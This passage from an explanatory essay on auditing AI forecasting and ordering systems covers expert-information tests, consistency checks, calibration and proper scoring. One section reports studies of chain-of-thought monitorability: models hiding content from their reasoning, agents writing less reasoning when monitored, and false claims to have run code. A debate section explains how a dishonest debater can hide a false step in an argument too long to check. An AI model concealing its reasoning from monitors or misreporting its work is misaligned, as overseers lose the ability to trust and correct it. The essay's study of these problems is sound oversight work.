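4. Repeat the coin tosses for the whole data set many times, say 1,000.
5. Find the share of these shuffled data sets with a loss at least as low as the real one, settling ties at random. This share is in effect the p-value, the probability of the expert doing so well by luck. (With 1,000 shuffles it cannot go below about 0.001.)

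Suppose two weeks have the same season, promotion and recent sales. A buyer forecast demand of 900 umbrellas for the first and 1,300 for the second, and actual demand was 850 and 1,250. The forecast errors add up to 100 umbrellas, and swapping the forecasts would raise the total to 800. One pair isn't enough evidence, because a guess would get the order right half the time. But if swapping would increase the error in each of ten such pairs, the real arrangement has the lowest total error of all 1,024 possible arrangements.

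Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Emergency physicians decided whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, uses nine characteristics such as pulse, blood pressure and hemoglobin. The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return within 30 days of being sent home.

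The physicians did poorly if judged on accuracy alone. They admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% had one of these outcomes, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the serious cases, compared with 99% for the physicians. A cutoff of 7 would have been right 79% of the time but missed 27% of the serious cases.

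ExpertTest nevertheless found that the physicians had information the score lacked. It compared 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine characteristics, so no algorithm trained on those characteristics could have distinguished the patients in a pair. Swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in 2 (p < 0.001).

In the other 956 pairs, the swap made no difference because the two decisions or the two outcomes were the same. A tiny p-value is strong evidence that some extra information exists, but it does not measure how much. The information may also have been easy to state. Alur and colleagues give the example of blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous. The score omits them, but a physician can ask the patient about them.

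### Turning the test round

An auditor can use the same procedure to test whether a machine has information that the stated factors lack. The learned system takes the expert's place, and the auditor pairs cases by season, promotion, recent sales and any other factors the company can name. Alur and colleagues designed the test for human experts, and several of its assumptions need attention when the auditor applies it to a machine.

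The list of factors has to leave out some of the machine's inputs. A deterministic model gives identical forecasts for identical inputs, so if the auditor paired cases on every input, each swap would exchange two equal forecasts and the test could never find anything. With a shorter list, a positive result means that the system draws useful information from inputs that aren't on the list. The auditor can then add those inputs one at a time. If the result disappears when weather is added, weather was probably the source, though the auditor should first check that enough close pairs remain.

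For the same reason, the reversed test and C can disagree. If a system combines rain and school holidays in a complicated way, C will be positive under a straight-line model. But if both factors are on the auditor's list, the paired weeks match on both and get the same forecast, so the reversed test finds nothing. A high C with no result from a large, well-matched test therefore suggests that the system is using known factors in an unfamiliar way. This is easier to investigate than an unlisted factor because the company knows which data to look at.

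Close matches matter more when auditing a machine than a human expert. If one week had a 10% discount and its partner had 15%, both the forecast and the demand may be higher in the second week, and the test will wrongly indicate that the system used hidden information when it only used the discount. Alur and colleagues limit this problem by assuming that experts don't distinguish finely between nearly identical cases. A learned model may react sharply to a small difference, so the auditor should insist on exact matches where possible.

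Shared events can also mislead the auditor. If a storm raises umbrella demand at 200 shops at once, pairing each shop's storm week with a calm week gives 200 apparent successes from a single forecast of rain. The auditor can avoid this by swapping the forecasts for all 200 shops together, so that the storm counts once.

The test suits forecasts better than actions, because demand forecasts and predicted arrival times can be compared with what happened. An order depends on the stock already in the building, so swapping the orders of two weeks with different stock levels makes no sense. Prices are even harder to test, because nobody knows how many coats would have sold at the other week's price. With forecasts, the auditor can also choose a loss function that fits the business. If the system reports the 90th percentile of umbrella demand, each unit by which demand exceeds that figure should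 count nine times as much as each unit by which it falls short.

Even a forecast can affect its own outcome when the company acts on it. Alur and colleagues set this possibility aside, but a retailer can't, because a high forecast leads to a large order, which lets the shop record high sales. One remedy is to log the system's forecasts for a few months without showing them to the buyer, who continues to set the orders.

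The system may still have extra information even if the test finds none. With only 100 pairs, the physicians' p-value was 0.061, above the usual 0.05 threshold. A long list of factors may leave few close pairs, and Alur and colleagues say their method does not scale well to such cases. But if several thousand well-matched pairs show no sign of extra information, a company has little reason to let the system depart far from the stated factors based on patterns nobody can see.

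A positive result does not show that a system is more accurate than a simple score. The physicians had extra information and were still less accurate than one. If a retailer's forecasting system passes the test, the system's departures from the stated factors contain some signal across many weeks, but the retailer still doesn't know whether this week's extra 500 umbrellas are part of that signal.

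### Changing details that should not matter

Some departures are plainly noise, and an auditor can find them without waiting for outcomes. In a consistency check, the auditor reruns a decision after changing something irrelevant, such as the order of the rows in the data file, and checks whether the answer changes. If the system orders 1,400 units when the product is a "black folding umbrella" and 1,100 when it is a "folding umbrella, black", part of the quantity has nothing to do with demand.

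The auditor has to decide beforehand which details are irrelevant, which is hard when the system may have found patterns nobody knows about. Changing an umbrella's color is a poor test because color may affect sales. A seemingly arbitrary product code may identify the supplier. Row order and equivalent wording are safer to change.

Repeating a decision with nothing changed is worthwhile for systems that use language models, for instance to read product descriptions or supplier emails, because these models often give different answers to the same question. A deterministic forecasting model doesn't need this check, since it gives the same output every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much this variation matters by giving 18 language models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions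 came in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that changed the names, wording or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. A stricter measure was the chance of getting all sixteen answers right when a model tried each of the four questions in a family four times. On that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. Small differences in single-try accuracy also became large ones. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

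If a model made errors at random on 3% of tries, it would get sixteen in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got wrong on only some. Repeating a question can't expose the first kind of error, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time, but asking variants of the question can. In most of the families where one of the twelve best models failed at all, it had trouble with exactly one question and answered the other three correctly every time.

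These rates don't apply directly to ordering systems. Kelly and colleagues picked questions that some earlier model had failed, and about three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Some variants also had a different correct answer from the original, so the benchmark tests whether a model remains correct, while a consistency check on a forecast tests only whether the forecast changes. *Measured or Real?* (2026) does support the general point, though. It tested 15 language models, small by current standards, on 2,365 multiple-choice questions in 32 formats with different wording, answer order and numbers of worked examples, and found that even accurate models could be unstable from one format to another.

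A system can pass every consistency check and still order 500 umbrellas too many each week. If it fails because its answers vary from run to run, the company can run it nine times on the same inputs and use the average, which cuts the random spread to about a third if the runs are independent. Averaging reduces scatter, as Bowman's equation does, but it also keeps whatever the system has learned beyond the stated factors, which a surrogate would lose.

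## Testing the reasons a system gives

The measurements so far cover hundreds of decisions at once and don't explain any particular order. To explain a single order, most companies rely on the reasons the system gives with it. The printout for the 1,400 umbrellas might start from a normal order of 800, then add 350 for the rain forecast and 250 for the school holiday. A buyer who reads that will probably sign, but an auditor needs to know whether the forecast and the holiday actually produced the number.

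The reasons given for a system's decision can come from three sources. Software outside the model can compute attributions by recording how the model's output changes with its inputs. A language model that makes the decision can write its own explanation of it. Researchers can also search the model's internal numbers for concepts, which are patterns that stand for something a person might recognize.

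| Source of the reason | Example | Evidence that it drove the order | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution computed from outside | Rain forecast, +350 | The order changes as predicted when the auditor changes the forecast | The figure depends on choices made by the software |
| The system's own account | "A wet holiday weekend is coming" | The order falls when the auditor removes the rain or the holiday, and holds when other inputs change | The account may omit a cause or rationalize a decision already reached |
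| Concept extracted from the internals | An internal pattern that was strong before past rushes | Weakening the pattern lowers the order by more than weakening random patterns does | The model may contain the pattern without using it |

An ordinary forecasting network produces no written reasons for its orders. If a vendor adds a language model to explain those orders in fluent English, the explanations come from a second model, and the auditor should treat them as attributions made from outside the network.

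### Changing the cause to see whether the decision follows

The basic test works for all three sources. The auditor runs it on a copy of the system, so it doesn't affect real orders.

1. Write down what the reason implies. If rain drove the order, a dry forecast should lower it, and the auditor notes by roughly how much.
2. Rerun the decision with nothing changed, to confirm that the system still orders 1,400.
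3. Change only the forecast and rerun.
4. Make changes of similar size to inputs the reason does not mention, for comparison.
5. Repeat this for a few hundred past orders that came with the same reason.

Nobody can do this with a human buyer, who would remember the first decision while making the second.

A true cause can still fail the test if another input would have led to the same decision. Suppose the policy orders 1,400 umbrellas when the forecast is wet or when online searches for umbrellas jump, and this week both happened. Changing either input alone leaves the order at 1,400, while changing both lowers it to 900. The auditor should therefore change related inputs together as well as one at a time.

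Changing one input alone can also create a week that could never occur, such as one with a dry forecast and overflowing rain gauges across the city. The policy was not trained on such weeks, so the order it places for one may be meaningless. Copying all the weather inputs from a real dry week is safer.

If the order falls as predicted, the forecast was one cause of its original size. To check for other causes, the auditor can keep the rain and the holiday fixed and replace the remaining inputs with values from other weeks. If the order stays near 1,400, the two reasons are close to a full account, but if it swings between 900 and 1,600, they leave out something important. Either way, the auditor doesn't learn whether rain brings in customers, because the test only measures what changes the model's output.

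### Attributions computed from outside

Many attribution tools use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it, and treat the inputs as the players. Suppose the policy orders 800 umbrellas in a dry week with no holiday, 1,000 with rain alone, 900 with the holiday alone and 1,400 with both. Adding rain first raises the order by 200, and adding it after the holiday raises it by 500, so rain is credited with the average, 350. The holiday is credited with the average of 100 and 400, which is 250. The two credits add up to the 600 umbrellas ordered above the original 800.

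These figures don't predict how the order would change under different conditions. With a dry forecast, this week's order would fall by 500, not the 350 attributed to rain. Without the holiday, it would fall by 400, not the 250 attributed to the holiday. Rain and the holiday strengthen each other's effect, and the Shapley rule divides that shared effect between them. A buyer who wants to know what to order if the forecast changes should rerun the policy instead of using the attribution.

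The result also depends on what the software compares the week with. If it used last year's holiday week, when the order was 900, the holiday would get no credit and rain would get 500. With 20 inputs, there are about a million combinations of present and absent ones, so the software usually samples them. It also has to substitute a value for each absent input, which can create the same impossible weeks as before. When two weather feeds carry nearly the same information, the credit may go to either one or be split between them.

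For images and game positions, the usual attribution is a saliency map, a heat map like those made for the retina networks. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the study in which grandmasters were taught AlphaZero's ideas, reviews earlier criticisms that these maps can be impossible to falsify, that viewers tend to see what they expect in them, and that some have given provably wrong results. An attribution is a quick way to choose which inputs to change first, but auditors should not include it in a finding until a rerun has confirmed it.

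### Written reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring this text for misbehavior as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But the text is itself an output of the model, and it may leave out the factors that determined the answer.

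An auditor can test for omissions by planting a possible cause. Suppose a purchasing system reads supplier emails, and one says that a rival chain has just bought 2,000 umbrellas. The auditor runs the decision with and without that sentence. If adding it raises the order from 900 to 1,400, but the written reasoning discusses only the weather both times, the reasoning has omitted a cause. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates this question of influence (why a model gave an answer) from the question of process (which steps it took). Written reasoning could report every step of the arithmetic correctly and still not mention the rival's purchase.

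Carefully reading the reasons a system gives cannot replace testing them. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a jury of three language models to judge other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. The jury was given the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer. For one of the models under review, its verdicts were fully right 42% of the time, while always voting "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across three reviewed models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as incorrect. It unanimously accepted one analysis which stated that stray null characters would make a program overflow its memory, although this is technically impossible in that code. Two human reviewers given the same material agreed with each other only moderately.

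In a second experiment, Li and colleagues added a hint from a supposed authority to factual questions, and a monitor correctly identified the cases where the hint had changed the answer. However, a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success was not evidence that the reasoning was faithful.

When a problem is too hard for a model to solve without written steps, it has to do at least part of the computation in the text. If the model can solve the problem without them, the text may play no part in its answer.

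Models have become much better at solving problems without writing out their steps. Working this way, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for models tested earlier. These figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, and are reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

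*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* separately used a wider set of tasks to estimate how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time without written reasoning. The estimate was probably 15 to 40 minutes, though Astra did too well on the tasks for them to measure this precisely. The same researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

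OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, reports that models get better at reasoning without written steps as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and that some changes in the network's design also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can make the model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains, and so can training on text from other models. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable.

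AISI also tested that kind of control. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models leave content out without being instructed to. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

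A buyer takes a few minutes to read an email and decide how much to order. Purchasing differs from mathematics, but a language model that can do 40 minutes of a student's mathematics without writing out its reasoning may well not need to write it out for a purchasing decision either. The auditor should assume that the model could have reached its decision without the reasons it wrote, and test those reasons by changing the inputs.

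### Training a model to report on itself

Training may also make a model better at describing its decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which they knew the right description. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make and five attributes to consider. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a condo. They gave each character a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights.

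The models learned the preferences well. Plunkett and colleagues used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights the models were applying, and these correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the weights assigned to the characters. In separate conversations, where the models could not see their earlier choices, the researchers asked them how heavily each attribute counted.

| Correlation between reported weights and the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
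|---|---|---|
| Original models, which had not learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports show that common sense was not enough to guess the answers. For the further training, Plunkett and colleagues gave the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The improvement carried over to choices on which the models had received no preference training, where the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The best result Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

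A correlation of 0.74 still leaves almost half of the variation in the weights unexplained. Plunkett and colleagues also don't know whether the models introspected or learning the preferences gave them a habit of describing those preferences correctly. The larger limitation for an auditor is that the models reported weights on named attributes, and a surrogate model can recover those weights from the decisions anyway. The experiment did not test whether a model can report a pattern that nobody has named.

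*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trains Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, to answer a wider range of questions about itself. The researchers add a separate "observer" role, which shares the model's internal numbers but earns rewards only for accurate answers about what the model does or would do in its normal role, the assistant. Some training questions are counterfactual, requiring the observer to give the probability that the assistant would behave in a certain way if the user's message were different. The researchers score these answers by running the edited message several times.

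On five tests of misbehavior, such as claiming to have run code that never ran, the observer scored an average of 0.907. This score is the probability of ranking a random bad case above a random good one, so guessing scores 0.5. Asking the assistant directly scored 0.776, and having a more capable outside model read the transcript scored 0.828. Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that the observer used information inside the model that an outsider lacks. The observer scored lower (0.823) when it reasoned in writing first, although part of that drop occurred because the scores were extracted differently.

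None of the tests involved ordering or pricing decisions. In the closest one, the observer had to predict which way irrelevant information about values would shift the assistant's numerical estimates. Another test had only 40 cases. The training method suits purchasing, though, because the answer to a counterfactual question about an order can be checked. An auditor could ask a language model that sets orders what it would buy if the forecast were dry, then give it a dry forecast and compare the order with its answer. Repeating this for a thousand past orders would give an error rate, which would show how far to trust the model's answers to similar questions that are too slow or costly to check.

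### Concepts found inside the model

A network turns each input into long lists of numbers, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. The more strongly the concept is present, the further the input lies in that direction. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* points out that a network may contain a concept without using it for its predictions, so finding such a direction does not prove that the concept affected a decision.

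They therefore tried amplifying concepts. They took chess puzzles on known strategic themes, 100 positions per theme, and nudged AlphaZero's internal numbers toward the relevant theme. AlphaZero then solved more of the puzzles on that theme, and the gain was largest for the directions that had best identified the theme in earlier tests. This is the basic test applied inside the model. It was possible because human players had already named the themes and collected puzzles for them. A retailer would first have to collect past weeks in which it knew a certain pattern should have raised the order.

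Li and colleagues instead tested the effect of removing a concept. They found a direction associated with identifying a security flaw and replaced each case's value along it with the average, which changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Doing the same with each of five random directions changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). Without this comparison, the researchers might have attributed all 15 changes to the concept, even though simply disturbing the network would have caused much of the effect.

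### Can tacit knowledge be taught?

Sorting newly hatched chicks by sex for commercial hatcheries is a standard example of a skill that is hard to explain. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that experts often claim to have no idea how they decide. They look at a chick's rear end and see that it is male or female. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, report that experts sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for less than half a second. The skill was thought to take years of practice.

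Biederman and Shiffrar showed 18 pictures to people who had never sexed chicks, and their guesses were little better than chance. The researchers then told the novices where to find a small structure that tends to bulge in males and to be flat or hollow in females. When the novices judged the pictures again, they did about as well as experts on the same set. The test was small and left out the handling of live chicks, but it showed that a large part of what the experts could not explain fit in a few sentences once somebody had found the feature.

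In the AlphaZero study, each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated three or four of the extracted concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a verbal rule. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles shown over the three stages |
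|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

The percentages are out of 12 puzzles per set for each of the first three players and 16 for the fourth. Together, the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The fourth improved by one puzzle. The study describes no comparison group that tried both sets without the lesson, so the second set may have been easier for some players. The players' comments are some of the better evidence that they learned. One grandmaster missed all four puzzles on a concept the first time, then praised AlphaZero's odd-looking bishop move because it provoked a weakness in the opponent's pawns. He or she later solved two of four new puzzles on that concept. On another concept, a player got an early puzzle right and a later one wrong. Several players mentioned AlphaZero's move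 in their notes and then played something else, perhaps out of habit.

Chess suits this kind of teaching because the rules never change, both players see the whole board, and a computer can play out moves that nobody chose. Everyone also knew that AlphaZero was stronger than the players it taught, so matching its moves was a reasonable measure of success. Chick sexing also has definite right answers. But nobody knows in advance that an ordering system is better than the buyer, and when a product sells out, sales records don't show the unmet demand that would settle the question. Teaching buyers to imitate the system might only spread its mistakes.

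The researchers also selected concepts that were easy to teach by first checking whether another network could learn them from examples. The chicks differ in one visible place, but if a forecast of a rush on umbrellas depends on small contributions from 40 inputs, there may be no single feature to point to.

### Notes scored by their usefulness

Imitative generalization, also called "learning the prior", is a proposal for testing lessons by their results. Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes developed it around 2020 in AI alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend. A machine searches for notes that help people predict. People use the notes to make predictions about past cases, and each set of notes gets a score for how plausible it seemed beforehand and how well the predictions fit. People then use the highest-scoring notes to make predictions about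 new cases, and a second model learns to imitate the people so that they don't have to make every prediction themselves.

In one example, four of 20 past weeks had a rush on umbrellas. Without notes, the buyer gives every week a 20% chance of a rush. With a note about rain on match days, the buyer gives each of the four rush weeks a 70% chance and each of the others 10%. Another set of notes just lists the four rush weeks.

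| Notes | Plausibility beforehand | Probability the buyer gives to what happened | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| "Expect a rush when it rains on a match day" | 1 in 50 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 1,100 |
| A list of the four rush weeks | 1 in 4,845 | 1 | 1 in 4,845 |

The list fits perfectly, but there are 4,845 ways to pick four weeks out of 20, so any particular list starts out very implausible. The match-day note is the better explanation and the only one that helps predict week 21.

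One weakness of the scoring is that somebody has to judge plausibility, and people have no good basis for judging unintuitive patterns. A buyer who thought the garden hose rule had a one-in-a-million chance of being true could reject it even if it were true. Notes that captured everything a large network had learned might also be far too long to read, and people would then need other machines to help use and assess them. Even a short note, such as "Add 300 if the supplier code ends in 7", may predict well without showing anybody why it works.

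Notes can also be useful without giving the original system's reasons. The match-day note could work even if the ordering policy had never used match schedules. This may not matter much to a company. If buyers with the notes forecast as well as the system on weeks that were not used to write or choose the notes, the company can rely on the buyers and the notes. If the system still does clearly better, the difference measures what the buyers did not learn from the notes.

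### Debate and the argument nobody can check

Debate, another proposal from alignment research, has two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. The judge does not need to understand the whole question, because each system has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters on physics problems and found a difficulty that bears directly on tacit knowledge.

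On one view, there are broadly two ways to know something: reasoning step by step, and learning from data and generalizing. Debate checks step-by-step reasoning. A debater who knows the answer through long experience must either justify that intuition to the judge or build a different argument that does not rely on it, and such an argument can be enormous.

A dishonest debater can defend a bad decision with an argument too long for the judge to check in full. Suppose the debater defends an order for 14,000 umbrellas with a 200-step argument in which exactly one step is false, and neither debater knows which. If the judge can check ten steps, there is a 5% chance of finding the false one. The other 95% of the time, all ten steps pass, just as they would in an honest argument. The honest opponent can only insist that there must be an error somewhere, and a dishonest opponent could say the same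 about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

The honest debater might have good grounds for expecting that the other side could find a flaw if there were one, and those grounds would help the judge decide whom to believe. But Barnes and Christiano note that they may be impossible to convey in the debate, for example if they are "an intuition based on seeing many examples". They also think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write out an argument a layperson could check. They had no solution, and suggested that people would have to find kinds of argument in which debaters reliably spot flaws, or grounds for trusting what models learn from data.

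Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial answer in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that smaller claim. The estimator no longer has to find the false step. It could give each of the 200 steps a 99.5% chance of being true, which, if the steps are independent, implies only about a 37% chance that all of them hold. A prover that can't locate the flaw can't easily show that any one of those estimates is wrong.

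An honest prover with a fragile argument would fail in the same way. Even if all 200 steps are true, each estimate is only half a percentage point too low, and an error that small is very hard to demonstrate. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions survive small errors in the estimates. An order built from separate forecasts for 200 shops is stable, because shifting every forecast by 0.5% moves a total of 1,400 umbrellas by just seven. An argument is unstable if it depends on a long chain of steps that must all be true. Nobody knows how many important business decisions have a stable argument behind them. The prover must also put its claims into terms that people can judge. The estimator has an easier task, because it can use a probability to express an intuition it cannot explain.

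## Scoring the probabilities a system reports

An auditor can check a probability without knowing the reasons behind it. If the ordering system reports a 90% chance that 1,400 umbrellas will cover demand, the week's sales will show whether they did. After a few hundred weeks with a reported chance of 90%, the auditor can compare that figure with how often the stock lasted.

A system doesn't need reasons to produce a probability. A forecasting model learns how widely outcomes varied in past cases with similar inputs. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts current models by how they express that variation. Some output percentiles, some output the parameters of a standard probability distribution, and some give a probability for each range of values. Others generate many possible futures, from which the user can read off the quantity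 that 90% of them do not exceed. Each method gives the auditor a number to compare with the outcome. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, hold that forecasts should be judged only by this comparison, whatever their source.

### Calibration and sharpness

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when it forecasts an 80% chance of a rush on umbrellas, a rush follows about 80% of the time. For a reported percentile, the auditor measures coverage, the share of outcomes at or below the reported value. A calibrated 90th percentile has a coverage of 90%.

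A forecaster can easily be calibrated without helping a buyer tell which weeks to stock up for. If 20 of the past 100 weeks had a rush and rushes stay that common, a forecaster who reports a 20% chance every week will be perfectly calibrated.

This forecaster lacks sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. "Between 900 and 1,100 umbrellas" is sharper than "between 200 and 3,000". Gneiting and colleagues want forecasts to be as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated. To show why, they simulated 10,000 forecasts from each of four forecasters. One had complete knowledge of current conditions, one ignored conditions and gave the same forecast every time, and two made deliberate errors. A standard calibration check, which plots the percentile of the forecast at which each outcome fell, looked almost the same for all four.

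### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule combines calibration and sharpness in one number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they really believe. The usual rule for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

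Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability, oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster believes a rush has an 80% chance. Reporting 80% gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while reporting 100% gives 0.20, so the forecaster does better by reporting what it believes. If the score used absolute instead of squared differences, reporting 80% would give 0.32 and reporting 100% would give 0.20. A company that trained or chose its system by absolute differences would therefore reward it for overstating its certainty.

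*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) uses a standard formula in which the Brier score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus a constant for how unpredictable the events are overall. Discrimination is how far the forecasts separate weeks with different chances of a rush. With 20 rushes in 100 weeks, the constant is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

| What the forecaster reports | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
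|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every week | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 80% for 20 weeks (16 have a rush), 5% for the other 80 (4 have a rush) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 100% for the same 20 weeks, 0% for the other 80 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The overconfident forecaster in the last row is miscalibrated but far more useful than the one who always says 20%. The company can correct the overconfident forecasts by reading every 100% as 80% and every 0% as 5%, but no such correction would improve a constant forecast of 20%.

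Order quantities need a score for percentiles. If the system reports q as the percentile at level τ (0.9 for the 90th) and demand turns out to be y, the quantile loss, also called pinball loss, is

τ × (y − q) if y is at least q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q.

At the 90th percentile, the loss is 0.9 for each umbrella of unmet demand and 0.1 for each one left over. Multiplying these by 10 gives the shop's costs of $9 and $1, so when an order follows the newsvendor rule, ten times the loss is the dollar cost of its unmet demand or leftover stock. With demand of 1,000, the orders of 900 and 1,400 have losses of 90 and 40.

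Checking both coverage and width is a poor substitute for using a proper score. Gneiting and Raftery generated 100,000 steps of an artificial series and compared three ways of making 95% ranges, all with almost exactly 95% coverage. They scored each range by its width plus 40 times the distance of any miss, so lower scores are better. The correct ranges had an average width of 4.00 and an average score of 9.55. A second method's ranges were narrower, averaging 3.79, but scored worse, at 10.64, because they shrank to a single point when the series was hardest to predict. The third method used the same wide range every time and scored 16.09.

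### What a wrong percentile costs

Suppose demand stays within the reported 90th percentile only 80% of the time. The umbrella order then sells out in 20% of weeks, twice as often as planned. One more umbrella would save $9 in those weeks and cost $1 in the others, so leaving it out loses the shop an average of about $1 a week ($1.80 minus $0.80).

We can calculate a figure for the whole order by assuming that demand follows a bell curve centered on 1,000. We also assume that the system gets the center right but reports 1,400 as the 90th percentile when it is actually the 80th.

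| | Average cost per order |
|---|---|
| What the company expects to pay when it orders 1,400 | $548 |
| What it actually pays | $931 |
| What the best order, about 1,609, would cost | $834 |

The company pays 70% more than it budgeted, but only 12% more than it needed to. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) describes a guarantee against each of these losses. "No surprises" means that users who trust the forecast pay, on average, what they expected. "No regrets" means that no other way of responding to the forecast would have lowered their average cost. For a yes-or-no event, a calibrated forecast gives every user both guarantees, whatever their costs.

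With more than two possible outcomes, the guarantees depend on who is using the forecast. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, therefore define calibration for a chosen group of users. A forecast is decision calibrated for the group if

average of ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p)) = average of ℓ(Y, δ(p)).

Here p is the forecast, δ is a rule that turns it into an action, and ℓ is the loss from that action. Ŷ is an outcome drawn from the forecast, and Y is the real outcome. The equation must hold for every pairing of a user's loss with a rule that is best for someone in the group. Both guarantees then follow, although "no regrets" covers only alternative rules from within the group.

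A system might give a parcel a 60% chance of arriving on Monday, 30% on Tuesday and 10% on Wednesday. The vendor may have shown only that the most likely day is right as often as the system states. Zhao and colleagues prove that this is enough for users who either act on the most likely outcome or accept a fixed loss for saying "I don't know", such as a manager who promises the customer Monday or makes no promise. A manager who owes a penalty for deliveries after Tuesday needs the 10% for Wednesday to be right, which the vendor would not have shown. Serving every possible user would require checking each full set of probabilities, and the amount of data needed becomes impractical as the number of possible outcomes grows. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only users who choose among a modest number of actions.

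Correct coverage at a single percentile gives a weaker guarantee. If demand stays at or below the reported 90th percentile 90% of the time overall, a shop that loses $9 on a missed sale and $1 on a leftover umbrella can't save money by adding the same number of umbrellas to every order. It might still save by raising its large orders and cutting its small ones. A shop that loses $4 on a missed sale and $1 on a leftover needs the 80th percentile, which may be wrong even when the 90th is right. Forecasting a shop's costs also requires the rest of the distribution.

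All these guarantees concern averages over many decisions, so they don't guarantee the quality of this week's 1,400. They also compare only rules that use the forecast alone, and a buyer with more information may be able to beat those rules. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) points out that earlier work mostly assumed losses that are linear in the prediction, which doesn't suit risk-averse users such as a small shop that one bad order could bankrupt.

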